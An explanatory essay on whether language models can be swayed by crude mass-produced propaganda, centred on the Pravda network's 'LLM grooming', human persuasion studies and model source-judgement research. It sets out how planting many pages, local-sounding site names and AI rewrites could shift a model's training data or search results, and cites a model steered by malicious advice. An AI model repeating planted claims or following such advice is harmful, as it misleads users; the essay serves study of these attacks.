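# Would capable language models be persuaded by low-quality propaganda that fails to persuade people?

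## What is the question, and where does it come from?

The Pravda network is a group of websites that copies articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translates them by machine and posts them in dozens of languages. In *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), the American Sunlight Project found that the sites were hard to use. They had no search function, photos and videos overlapped, and the homepages often stopped scrolling after a few items. The site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in two days of January 2025, but it had only 955 visits in the previous December, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds.

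The Project, a nonprofit that tracks disinformation, concluded that the network was probably aimed mainly at crawlers rather than people. Crawlers are programs that collect web pages for search engines and for training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Project's researchers pointed out that Russian propagandists know how to appeal to people when they want to, since the state broadcaster RT runs clear, searchable sites. The researchers inferred this from circumstantial evidence and did not rule out other explanations. For example, publishing so many articles might help them reach people indirectly, through Wikipedia pages and news sites that link to them, and people tend to believe a claim more readily after seeing it several times.

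If the inference is right, the people who run the network are betting that text too crude to hold a person's attention for half a minute can still change what a language model says. It is equally plausible that it won't, since a capable model can recognise a badly translated article with no evidence in it and may give it little credit. But the first and largest part of the model's training rewarded predicting text, and a model can predict a bad argument very well without rejecting it. Propaganda here means text produced to move its readers towards a position, whatever its truth or quality.

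### How text reaches a model

Text can reach a model through its training, through the prompt, or through a web search.

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers collect a vast body of text, the corpus, and have the model predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and training reduces the total penalty. This formula doesn't measure truth, so a false sentence receives the same penalty as a true one that is equally hard to predict.

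In post-training, developers then turn the text predictor into an assistant with a consistent manner and policies. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* divides this stage into two parts. In one, developers reinforce answers that fit the values they want, such as honest answers or refusals to help with bombs. In the other, the model works on problems with checkable answers, such as in mathematics or programming, and developers reinforce whatever strategies succeed.

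Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Researchers rely heavily on it because repeating the pretraining of a large model for an experiment costs too much. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they train the model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of how AI may develop, warns that this makes the documents much more salient than they would be in the middle of a pretraining corpus. So documents that affect a model through fine-tuning might not have the same effect if they were scattered across the web.

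The prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it, including the user's question, the conversation so far, and any article the user has pasted in. This text is said to be "in context." It does not change the model's weights, and its influence ends with the conversation unless the service stores it.

Retrieval fetches web pages or documents into the prompt so that the model can answer from them. A search engine picks the pages, so a propagandist has to get past it before reaching the model. A chatbot's operator can block a website from its searches, but removing a text's influence from the model's weights is much harder and may require retraining.

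### One claim, three outcomes

Take an invented claim: the council of a small port called Varnholm poisoned the town's own water and blamed a neighbouring country.

A user gives a language model an article that accuses a council of wrongdoing and cites evidence, such as a laboratory report and the minutes of a council meeting. The model had rated the council as probably innocent. After comparing the evidence with whatever else it has on the matter, it rates the council as probably guilty. This is persuasion, a change of belief that comes from weighing what a text offers as reasons. If the model did change its belief this way, the change should depend on those reasons, so replacing the laboratory report with an insult should shrink or eliminate it.

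Now suppose that a developer's training corpus contained four thousand pages repeating the claim. Somebody later asks the model who poisoned the water at Varnholm, with no article in the prompt, and the model names the council. This is absorption, a change in what a model says or does because it was trained on a text, whether or not it evaluated the text. The answer alone isn't enough to tell whether it did, so it is more informative to vary the number of pages and the quality of their argument. If the number of copies has a large effect and the quality of the argument has almost none, then "persuaded" is the wrong word, even though the person asking gets the same answer either way.

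A third outcome is citation, where a chatbot with web search fetches one of the pages and links to it in its answer. The answer may repeat the page's claim as fact, report it as an allegation, or refute it. A citation count doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it is weak evidence of persuasion.

"Belief" is a loose word to use of a program, but here it is enough that researchers can check whether an answer stays the same when the question is reworded and whether it carries over to related questions, such as whether Varnholm's mayor should resign. A model that names the council only when the question closely resembles the training pages has learned something closer to a sentence than a belief. A model's behaviour may also differ from its answers. For example, an assistant might deny the claim whenever someone asks and still leave Varnholm out of a travel guide.

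### What makes a text low-quality

A text can be weak in at least five ways, and "low-quality" here covers a text with any of them:

- Its argument is poor. The grounds do not support the conclusion, or it offers no grounds.
- Its prose is poor. The Pravda site aimed at Taiwan spelled BRICS, the bloc of emerging economies, as "BRIKS", a slip that comes from machine translation out of Russian.
- Its source is unreliable, for instance an anonymous Telegram channel or an outlet with a record of invention.
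- Its claim is implausible, given what else is known.
- It shows visible signs of mass production. The American Sunlight Project found identical content on the network's pages for North Korea and for Syria.

The writing, argument and accuracy of a text often differ in quality. When a Pravda site copies a carefully written RT article, the copy may have spelling errors and forty duplicates, but its argument is still reasonably competent. A forged press release can be fluent, tightly argued and false, while a local volunteer may post a true but badly written account of the Varnholm affair. A model that discounts clumsy writing might therefore wrongly discount the volunteer's account and be no harder to fool with a polished lie. An experiment that varies only the spelling cannot show how a model treats bad arguments.

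### Three debates that led to the question

Some writers now publish partly to influence future models. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *You Should Write More Online*, argued that people who keep their writing off the public web erase their facts, values and preferences from those models. He wrote that he would pay to be sure his website is in the training data. He also thought that early text might matter most, because later models will train partly on the output of earlier ones, so a small early influence could affect every model that follows.

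The economist Tyler Cowen made a more practical version of the argument in *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, a column first published by Bloomberg in January 2025. He argued that because more and more people ask chatbots questions, persuading a model "even a smidgen" extends a writer's influence over people. He advised writers who dislike a model's current take on a topic to publish more material for it to draw on, and to make that material free to read. He added, as conjecture, that models may have picked up human norms of reciprocity and may favour authors who treat them as important. He also said writers could gain a kind of intellectual immortality, since a model that has learned from their work can tell their great-grandchildren what they thought.

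These recommendations make quite different assumptions about models. Giving a model "something extra to think about" assumes that it weighs reasons, while flattery assumes that something other than reasons can sway it. Gwern's case doesn't require any weighing; he argues that text affects a model because the model has to learn to predict it. The main question in The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, a survey of these writers, is whether such influence would last. Ideas that enter the training data now might gain strength with each new generation of models, as Gwern hopes, or they might fade as models come to rely less on human writing. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, told the magazine that the second case would leave a "rather uninspiring amount of influence".

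The debate about states concerns much the same technique, used with worse intentions. The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" (LLM is short for large language model) for publishing claims online en masse to get language models to repeat them. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, went further than the Project's cautious wording and called it "almost certain" that the Pravda network is meant to shape models' responses. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, has been open about such an aim. The Decoder reported that he told a conference that the more diverse the information is, the more it influences training and "the future AI". If Dougan is right about diversity, the verbatim copies that fill the Pravda sites are a poor way to influence models.

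Participants in this debate sometimes mean different routes by which propaganda reaches a model. The American Sunlight Project wrote mainly about training data. About a week later, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), of the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, described the same network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. When the Project revisited its theory in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, it defined grooming by the intent to manipulate the "outputs" of models, which covers both routes. That definition suits a watchdog concerned with the answers users receive, but it is less useful for finding out whether a model was persuaded.

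The third debate is about fiction. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, worried that text predicting wicked AI may help to produce it. He calls the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The AI Futures Project replied that, if so, a million stories about kind and cooperative AI ought to put everyone in a great place. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on that reply, thought at the time that he was joking. He later awarded Aaron Silverbook 5,000 dollars to generate about five thousand novels in which AI goes well (Astral Codex Ten, *ACX Grants Results 2025*, 2025). By the definition above, these novels are also propaganda, though for a cause that most people would support, and the plan does not depend on anyone enjoying them.

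### Alexander's dilemma

Alexander illustrates the difficulty in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*. He asks whether a good argument for atheism, if he wrote one and it ended up in the training data of future models, would make them any more likely to be atheists.

Perhaps a model's opinion is a weighted average of everything its corpus contains on the subject. If each text has a position x and a weight w, the opinion is the sum of w·x divided by the sum of w. A single essay set against a million comments of weight 1 would need a weight of about ten thousand to make up one per cent of the total. Alexander's essay would have almost no effect among millennia of writing on religion. Only people who publish in bulk, as Silverbook does, would noticeably shift the model's opinion.

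Or perhaps the model thinks the question through for itself. Then sheer volume has no influence, but the essay may have none either, because a superintelligent model could reason far beyond anything Alexander had to offer. He concluded that writing matters only if a well-made essay still counts for something against millions of sloppy Reddit comments, thousands of journal articles, and the model's own growing ability to reason. He asked what theory of AI motivation would give that result, but did not supply one.

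The first possibility helps the propagandist, most of all in a data void, a subject on which little reliable text exists, so that whoever writes about it dominates the results. If the web holds twenty honest pages about Varnholm and a propagandist plants 180 more, the planted pages make up nine tenths of the total, and under simple averaging they prevail however bad they are. The second possibility seems to hurt the propagandist, since a model that thinks for itself should reject arguments that do not work.

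There are possibilities between these two, though. Alexander wrote of a *weighted* average, and much depends on where the weights come from. If training gives careful text a thousand times the weight of spam, an averaging model will behave much like a judicious one. Thinking also has limits that matter more for Varnholm than for atheism. A model can perhaps work out for itself whether an argument about God is valid, but it can't work out what went into a town's water supply last spring without reports, and it has to decide which of those to trust. A very intelligent model that had only planted pages to go on could reason well and still be wrong.

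Alexander thought that, for now, post-training would override both possibilities. He expected companies to train their models to be neutral about religion because the subject is too sensitive to leave to the corpus. Even without direct training on religion, he thought, the other values companies instil would shift a model's religious opinions. His example was that training for helpfulness draws models towards Buddhism. The AI Futures Project made a similar argument about Anthropic's model Claude, which seems to share the company's interest in altruism and animal rights even though most people who write on the internet care less about either.

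This argument is fairly strong for a model's values and manner, but weaker for particular facts. A company can train a model to be even-handed about Russia and Ukraine, or to ask for evidence before it accuses anyone, and that might make a good deal of propaganda less effective. But the company's staff have presumably never heard of Varnholm, and if post-training includes nothing about the town's water, the model has to answer from whatever is in its pretraining data or search results.

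## Does crude propaganda really fail to persuade people?

Anyone who asks whether a model would fall for propaganda that people resist is assuming that people do resist it. The Pravda network's site aimed at the United States had so few visitors that it can hardly have persuaded many Americans directly, but more of them might have believed it if they had read it. Researchers have shown people real propaganda from other campaigns and then asked for their views, and many agreed with it.

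### What happens when people read it

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) used six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. The articles were 151 to 308 words long and contained typos and grammatical errors. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Another claimed that the United States had faked reports of a Syrian chemical attack to justify bombing an air base. The researchers also had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write three articles on each topic. They gave it a sentence or two from the original article, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate.

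In a December 2021 study, 8,221 American adults each rated the main claims on four topics without reading about them, then read articles on the other two topics and rated those claims too.

| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with its claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all of them | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that never made the claim | 45.6% |
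| GPT-3 articles written from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| Edited prompt, best article on each topic only | 52.7% |

The original articles nearly doubled agreement, although only 38.7 per cent of respondents found them trustworthy and only 52.4 per cent thought they were well written. One of the GPT-3 articles, on American drone strikes, gave contradictory death tolls of more than ten people a day, seven a month and four a week. The paper does not name it among the three articles that were clearly less persuasive than the originals.

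The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of bad prose, though. For the edited prompt, the researchers both cleaned up the example articles and stated the claim more plainly, so either change could explain the slightly higher agreement.

Stafford, in a review also titled *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, trusted the procedure but doubted that it had measured persuasion. The respondents were members of an online survey panel, clicking through text with nothing at stake, and he questioned whether they would have bet money on their answers or changed their vote. The control group had read nothing, while the others had just read that a claim was true before being asked whether they agreed with it. Stafford thought someone with no strong view could reasonably answer that it might be true. He also dismissed the 52.7 per cent figure, because selecting the best-performing articles is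 bound to raise the average.

These are good objections, and they apply equally to a follow-up by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025). *Generative propaganda* studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023 the site mostly copied articles from outlets such as RT almost word for word, and then it began using GPT-3 to rewrite them. Some rewritten articles still contained comments from the model, including a note that the text favoured Republicans and Trump, as instructed. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods. Both sets raised agreement substantially, with no significant difference between them. But the researchers asked whether respondents agreed "with the author of the piece", which may have encouraged them to agree.

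DC Weekly also had some success outside the survey. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated on social media its false story that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted, and think the copied and rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper. If so, the crude text didn't have to persuade anybody by itself.

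Goldstein's articles had weak prose and weak sources, but their claims were not absurd. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the reverse, dubious claims argued fluently. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which was instructed to argue either for or against it. Participants rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

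With its safeguards removed, the model raised confidence by 13.7 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had similar effects (up 11.9, down 12.9). In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered confidence by 11.2 points but raised it by only 4.8. The increase was smaller partly because the model ended up arguing against the theory in some conversations, but even when it argued for the theory as instructed, the effect was about two thirds smaller than for the standard version.

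This looks more like persuasion in the strict sense, because the size of the change depended on the evidence the model could offer. Participants also responded to correction: in the first experiment, a second conversation rebutting the false claims left them 5.8 points less confident than they had been at the start. So implausibility is not much of an obstacle when a claim is argued well, at least among undecided people, who were the only ones the researchers included. This doesn't show that a bad argument would have worked. Participants in the first experiment rated the strength of the pro-conspiracy arguments at 4.11 out of 5 on average, and few readers would rate a Pravda article that highly.

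### Why campaigns show so little effect

Persuasion is much harder to find outside surveys. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns with nine new ones. Its best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. It found two rare exceptions. The first was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in identifying voters it could persuade. The second was when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect decayed.

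The second exception helps to reconcile these results with Goldstein's, since his respondents also answered straight after reading. People may agree with an article just after reading it without voting differently months later. But Kalla and Broockman's result counts against the idea that crude propaganda fails because it is crude. American campaigns employ professionals, and if their work also has an average effect of zero, poor quality can't be the main reason that foreign propaganda does no better.

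Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied propaganda from an organisation closely linked to the Russian government. The agency ran accounts that posed as Americans before the 2016 election. The researchers roughly estimate that its posts may have reached 32 million Americans on Twitter. They surveyed 1,496 American users several times during the campaign and matched the answers to the posts in each person's feed.

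One per cent of these users accounted for 70 per cent of all exposures to the Russian accounts. In the last month of the campaign, the median user's feed contained no posts from these accounts, and the average was about four a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who already favoured Trump, saw about nine times as many posts from the Russian accounts as Democrats or independents did.

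Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in people's positions, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. For all but one of 18 measures of attitudes and perceived polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). They stress that the study is observational, so it can't prove the posts had no effect. It also covers only Twitter, and people may not have read every post in their feeds.

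If the estimate is right, a likely reason is that most people saw very few of the Russian posts, and those who saw the most tended to agree with them already. The posts would then have rarely reached people they could persuade, which is compatible with Goldstein's finding that people who read such material often agree with it, at least for a few minutes.

### Repetition

Propagandists with poor arguments can still make their claims seem truer by repeating them. This is called the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge a statement as truer after meeting it before. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues in which people rated the truth of a mixture of true and false statements, then rated other mixtures two and four weeks later that included some of the same statements. They gave higher ratings to the statements they had already seen,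 whether true or false.

The usual explanation is that people take ease of reading as a sign of truth. This is often sensible, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that repetition and more legible colour contrast also make a sentence easier to process. Readers notice that the sentence is easy to read but don't notice why.

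In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) tested this on the kind of claims propagandists use. They asked 296 American adults how interesting they found 36 statements, half of them conspiracy theories and half false trivia. Immediately afterwards, the participants rated the truth of those 36 statements and 36 new ones on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Conspiracy statements averaged 2.83 when new and 2.91 when repeated, while trivia statements averaged 2.80 and 2.95. Repetition therefore raised the perceived truth of conspiracy theories only very slightly, and their average rating stayed on the "false" side of the scale.

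Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the statements seemed truer the more often they were repeated. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) found that repetition can raise the perceived truth of statements that contradict what people already know, and the climate study found the effect even among people who endorse climate science.

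*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. On average, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The effect was 0.47 among people who simply read the statement when they first saw it, but only 0.10 among those who had to judge its truth straight away. When there were cues that a statement was false, people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Cues that the source was unreliable also reversed the effect, by a wide margin, though few studies had tested them.

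### Propaganda that doesn't need to convince

Some crude propaganda may work on people without changing what they think is true. The political scientist Haifeng Huang, who studies China, has argued that a state can use heavy-handed propaganda to signal its power. Suppose a new government made every shop in Varnholm display a poster blaming the old council for the water. The townspeople might find the poster ridiculous, but they would also learn that the government can make every shopkeeper put one up, and they might keep their doubts to themselves. A clumsy poster may even signal power better than a subtle one, since everyone can see that the shopkeepers were forced to display it.

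In *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes signalling part of a broader argument that propaganda has little power to persuade. As Stafford summarises it, propaganda encourages people to say what they already believe, helps them coordinate around those beliefs, and lets a government show which beliefs are acceptable. Apart from these effects, Mercier sees no good evidence that propaganda has persuaded anyone. That seems too strong given Costello's experiments, although they tested conversations with a debater who answers every objection, which are very different from posters.

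If Huang is right, a state may keep producing text that convinces nobody, because persuasion was never its purpose. The threat behind the text would presumably not affect a language model, which has no job or liberty to lose, but a crawler can still collect the text.

### Which human defences could a model have?

Not reading crude propaganda is the defence with the best evidence. Most Americans did not visit the Pravda site, and most of the users Eady and colleagues studied had few Russian posts in their feeds. A model in training cannot skip a page or stop partway through, though a developer can remove the page beforehand. Retrieval is more like human reading in this respect, since a search engine may never return the page.

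Inattention protects people less reliably. Someone who skims an article won't follow its argument but may still find the claim familiar next time, and Ye and colleagues found that repetition swayed passive readers more than people who judged each statement as they read. A model can't skim in training, but nobody asks it to judge the text either. In that respect it resembles Bowes and Fazio's participants, who rated how interesting the statements were. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the human effect seems to come from a feeling of ease, and repetition may not produce anything similar in a model.

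Distrust of the source seems to work well when people know what the source is. But Goldstein and colleagues told respondents where the articles came from only after the survey, and DC Weekly invented its journalists. A model could in principle have this defence too, and could draw on the records of far more outlets than any reader knows. It would need some sign of the source in the text itself, however, and a copied article often loses its original byline.

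Prior knowledge is the defence against propaganda that we would most expect a capable model to have. It protects people unreliably, since repetition can make a claim more believable even when they know better, but they seem to use their knowledge more when something prompts them to judge a claim as they read. A large model knows more about Syria or vaccines than almost any survey respondent, but during pretraining it is still acquiring that knowledge from the same corpus that contains the propaganda.

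## Why might a model that understands a text discount it?

The main reason to expect a capable model to resist crude propaganda is that it understands what it reads. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A capable model understands a text about as well as a person does.
2. Understanding a text includes seeing that its argument is weak or its source is biased.
3. A reader who sees this does not change their mind much.
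4. So a capable model will not change its mind much either.

Gwern made an informal version of this argument in *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*. Some people had tried to trick models with forged text, such as a description of a 2040 paper called "A Formal Proof of AGI Safety", hoping the model would supply the proof. They mostly got poor answers or obvious science fiction. Gwern argued that a self-fulfilling prophecy works only on those who believe it, and that the models could tell the text had been made up in the 2020s. He expected such tricks to get harder as models improved.

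### Working out who wrote a text

A language model trained only to predict the next token can still learn about authors, because information about the author makes prediction easier. Suppose half the pages about Varnholm come from a propagandist who always writes "the Varnholm regime", and half come from newspapers that write "the Varnholm council". A model that doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of page can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A model that uses earlier sentences to identify the kind of page might give the right word a probability of 0.9, which reduces the penalty to about 0.11. Training therefore favours whatever helps the model identify the writer, even though the pages aren't labelled by author.

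Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on a made-up encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some a different set, and some both, contradictions included. He trained a small language model on 10,000 articles without labelling the authors. A simple classifier could then identify the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token of an article. He also describes an earlier model, trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which one unit came to track whether the reviewer liked the product.

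Current models can often even name a text's author. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, showed models a single text, with no web access, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55 per cent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. Models need to have seen a lot of the person's writing in training to do this. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, failed to identify the author of any of the 91 stories by writers it did not know.

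For propaganda, the kind of writer who produced a page usually matters more than the writer's name. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 per cent of entirely AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. They also asked models to judge separately who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right on 27 per cent of texts, while Fable 5.2 did so on 91 per cent, and models' scores closely tracked their general capability. However, the researchers left machine-translated web spam out of the human texts, so we can infer little from the low false-alarm rate about how a model would classify a typical Pravda article.

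Models can also often recognise an unreliable outlet. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave three models from 2024 the homepage text of 2,302 news sites. The models flagged between 85 and 97 per cent of the sites that NewsGuard rates as unreliable. But GPT-4o mini also flagged a third of the reliable ones, and all three models were more likely to flag a reliable site if it leaned right. The models justified their ratings with words like "sensationalism" and "conspiracy", and the words they picked out from unreliable homepages included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". This suggests they relied heavily on tone and topic. If so, they might rate a fake newspaper as reliable if it sounded calm.

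A site's name can also mislead a model. In one example from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), a Llama model gave medium credibility to witneygazette.com, a site it had never encountered, because the name suggested a local newspaper in Oxfordshire. The site was not a local newspaper. A propagandist could presumably get the same benefit by giving a site a name that sounds like a local newspaper's, such as "Varnholm Gazette".

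### Judging the argument

Models agree with people fairly well about which of two arguments is better when the difference is large. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested Gemma-4 31B, an open Google model, on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. They showed it each pair in both orders and scored only the pairs where it chose the same argument both times. The model agreed with people 95 per cent of the time when they strongly preferred one argument, but only 57.1 per cent of the time, not much better than chance, when they had little or no preference. On another set of arguments, it agreed with each of three experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another.

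An article that offers no grounds for its claims should usually be an easy case, so these results support the argument better than an overall average would. The averages are less impressive. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested twelve open models, and the best reached a kappa of 0.493 with human judgments (kappa measures agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But people also disagree about arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two human experts compared 180 pairs of legal arguments and agreed on which was more likely to persuade a judge in only 100 of them. The models that acted as judges in that study consistently ranked GPT-4o's arguments as the least persuasive, while neither expert ranked them last.

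Models have more trouble saying exactly what is wrong with a text. In *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026), GPT-4o scored about 59 out of 100 at naming specific propaganda techniques, on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. GPT-4o is an old model, and a reader can distrust a rant without being able to name the technique it uses.

A bigger problem might be that models are too charitable. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared how models and people explain a whistleblower's motives. The models rated self-interest and intent to harm lower than people did, and duty and concern for others higher. The researchers also looked for these motives in the models' internal states. The signal for the malicious motives was weak there too, so the models were not hiding a harsher opinion. But a whistleblower is a fairly sympathetic figure, and models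 may be less charitable to an anonymous website.

### How far should a sceptical reader move?

*Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) describes how people adjust how much they believe a speaker according to what the speaker knows and why they are talking. Bayes' rule shows why this is sensible and how much it can change their beliefs.

Suppose a reader starts with a 1 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 99, that the council poisoned Varnholm's water, and then finds a page accusing the council. The reader should multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that such a page would appear if the claim were true divided by the probability that it would appear if the claim were false. Accusations are easy to publish, so suppose these probabilities are 60 and 50 per cent. The ratio is then 1.2, the new odds are 1.2 to 99, and the probability rises to about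 1.2 per cent.

Now the reader finds 49 more pages like it. If they treat all fifty as independent, they multiply the odds by 1.2 fifty times, or by about 9,100, and the odds become about 92 to 1 in favour. But if they recognise the pages as copies of one source, the 49 extra pages add nothing, because the source would have made the copies whether or not the claim was true. The probability then stays near 1.2 per cent.

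| Independent sources the reader counts | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 99 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 6.2 to 99 | 5.9% |
| 26 | 114 to 99 | 54% |
| 50 | 92 to 1 | 99% |

To discount the pages properly, a reader has to notice both that each one is weak and that they have a common origin. A perfectly rational reader who treats each page as very weak evidence will still end up almost certain of the claim if they mistake fifty copies for fifty independent sources.

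A model can easily tell that verbatim copies share a source. This is harder if the propagandist uses a language model to rewrite the article, as DC Weekly did with articles from RT and others, and produces fifty versions. The rewrites may still contain clues, since Desai and colleagues found that having an AI rewrite a text only partly hid its human author. A model that recognises machine-written prose on fifty obscure sites also has some reason to suspect a single operator, but this is weak evidence by itself because many honest people now write with AI.

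### When a weak argument backfires

A feeble argument can even make its conclusion less likely, giving a likelihood ratio below 1. Suppose a hostile government will accuse the council whether or not it is guilty, using the best evidence it can find. If the council is guilty, the government has a 70 per cent chance of finding something that looks solid, such as a laboratory report. If the council is innocent, that chance is only 10 per cent. When the government finds nothing solid, it publishes only insults, which happens 30 per cent of the time if the council is guilty and 90 per cent of the time if it is innocent. A page of insults therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third, and a reader who began with even odds should now put the probability of guilt at 25 per cent.

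Weak evidence for a claim can make people believe it less, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) models a speaker who chooses what to say by its usefulness, U = U_epi + β·U_pers. U_epi is how well it truthfully informs the listener, U_pers is how far it moves the listener towards the speaker's goal, and β is how strongly the speaker wants to persuade. If listeners think β is zero, they take weak evidence more or less at face value. If they think β is large, they expect the speaker to lead with the strongest evidence available, so weak evidence suggests that there is nothing better. To estimate β, listeners need some idea of who is speaking and why.

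One experiment tested whether weak evidence for a claim can make people doubt it, using a game about five hidden sticks. A contestant saw all five and showed one to a judge, hoping to convince the judge that the sticks were long on average (or short, in other rounds). The 723 participants first said which stick they thought a contestant would show, then acted as judges themselves. About two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a stick that only barely favoured the contestant's side, their average belief in that side fell to 34.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. The average for the other participants stayed at 50.1.

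This effect probably protects readers less against mass-produced propaganda than against a lawyer or a newspaper columnist. The Pravda network only copies articles, and nobody picks the strongest evidence for each page. Readers can infer little from one flimsy article in such a network about whether better evidence exists, so the article's likelihood ratio should be close to 1. If thousands of pages accused the council and none included a laboratory report, that would be a stronger sign that there was nothing better.

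### Noticing a weakness and using it

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a model that can recognize a flaw in a source will take it into account. A model that could identify a source's bias if asked about it may still ignore that bias when asked who poisoned the water, because nothing in that question directs it to the bias.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this gap in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* They had models rate a product, the trustworthiness of the person recommending it, and that person's incentives, then checked whether the product ratings matched what a rational reader would conclude from the other two. In short invented scenarios, four leading models of the time did well, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.91. With 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube, the correlations for three of those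 models were all below 0.2. The models rated the channels' motives but barely used those ratings when judging the products. Telling the models to consider those motives helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's correlation from about zero to 0.31 in one version of the test.

Newer models show a similar gap between how they judge advice and how they act on it. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, tasks such as finding a safe download among malware sites or the best deal among listings that included a scam. On their own, the models solved roughly 70 per cent of the tasks. When GPT-5 gave them malicious advice, their success rate fell by 40.6 percentage points on average. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (ideal), malicious advice averaged −0.47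 and helpful advice 0.54.

Robinson and colleagues concluded that the models could evaluate the advice but were too trusting to do so unprompted. The ratings are averages, though, so we can't be sure the models followed the same pieces of advice they would have rated badly. A system that asked for the rating separately and then used it to decide whether to follow the advice recovered 36.4 points. It also lost 17.2 points when the advice was good, so part of its benefit came from ignoring advisers in general. The experiment varied the adviser's honesty, and the malicious advice was fluent and tailored to the task, so we can't tell whether the models would have been as trusting towards something badly written.

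### The prompt and the training data

The argument from comprehension is reasonably strong for text in the prompt. When a model reads the article about Varnholm, it has already learned what propaganda looks like, and it can compare the article with everything else it has learned before it answers. If the user asks whether the article is credible, the model should usually discount a crude one. If the user just asks what happened, the model could still discount it, but Wu and Robinson's results make this less certain. The same applies to pages from a web search.

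The argument is weaker for training data. A model that recognises a propagandist halfway down a page can predict the rest better, and training rewards it for that whether or not the page is accurate. Goedecke, a blogger on software engineering, takes roughly this view in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*. He argues that models don't decide what to take from their training data, and that a text's influence depends on how much of it there is and how well it fits the model's overall "personality".

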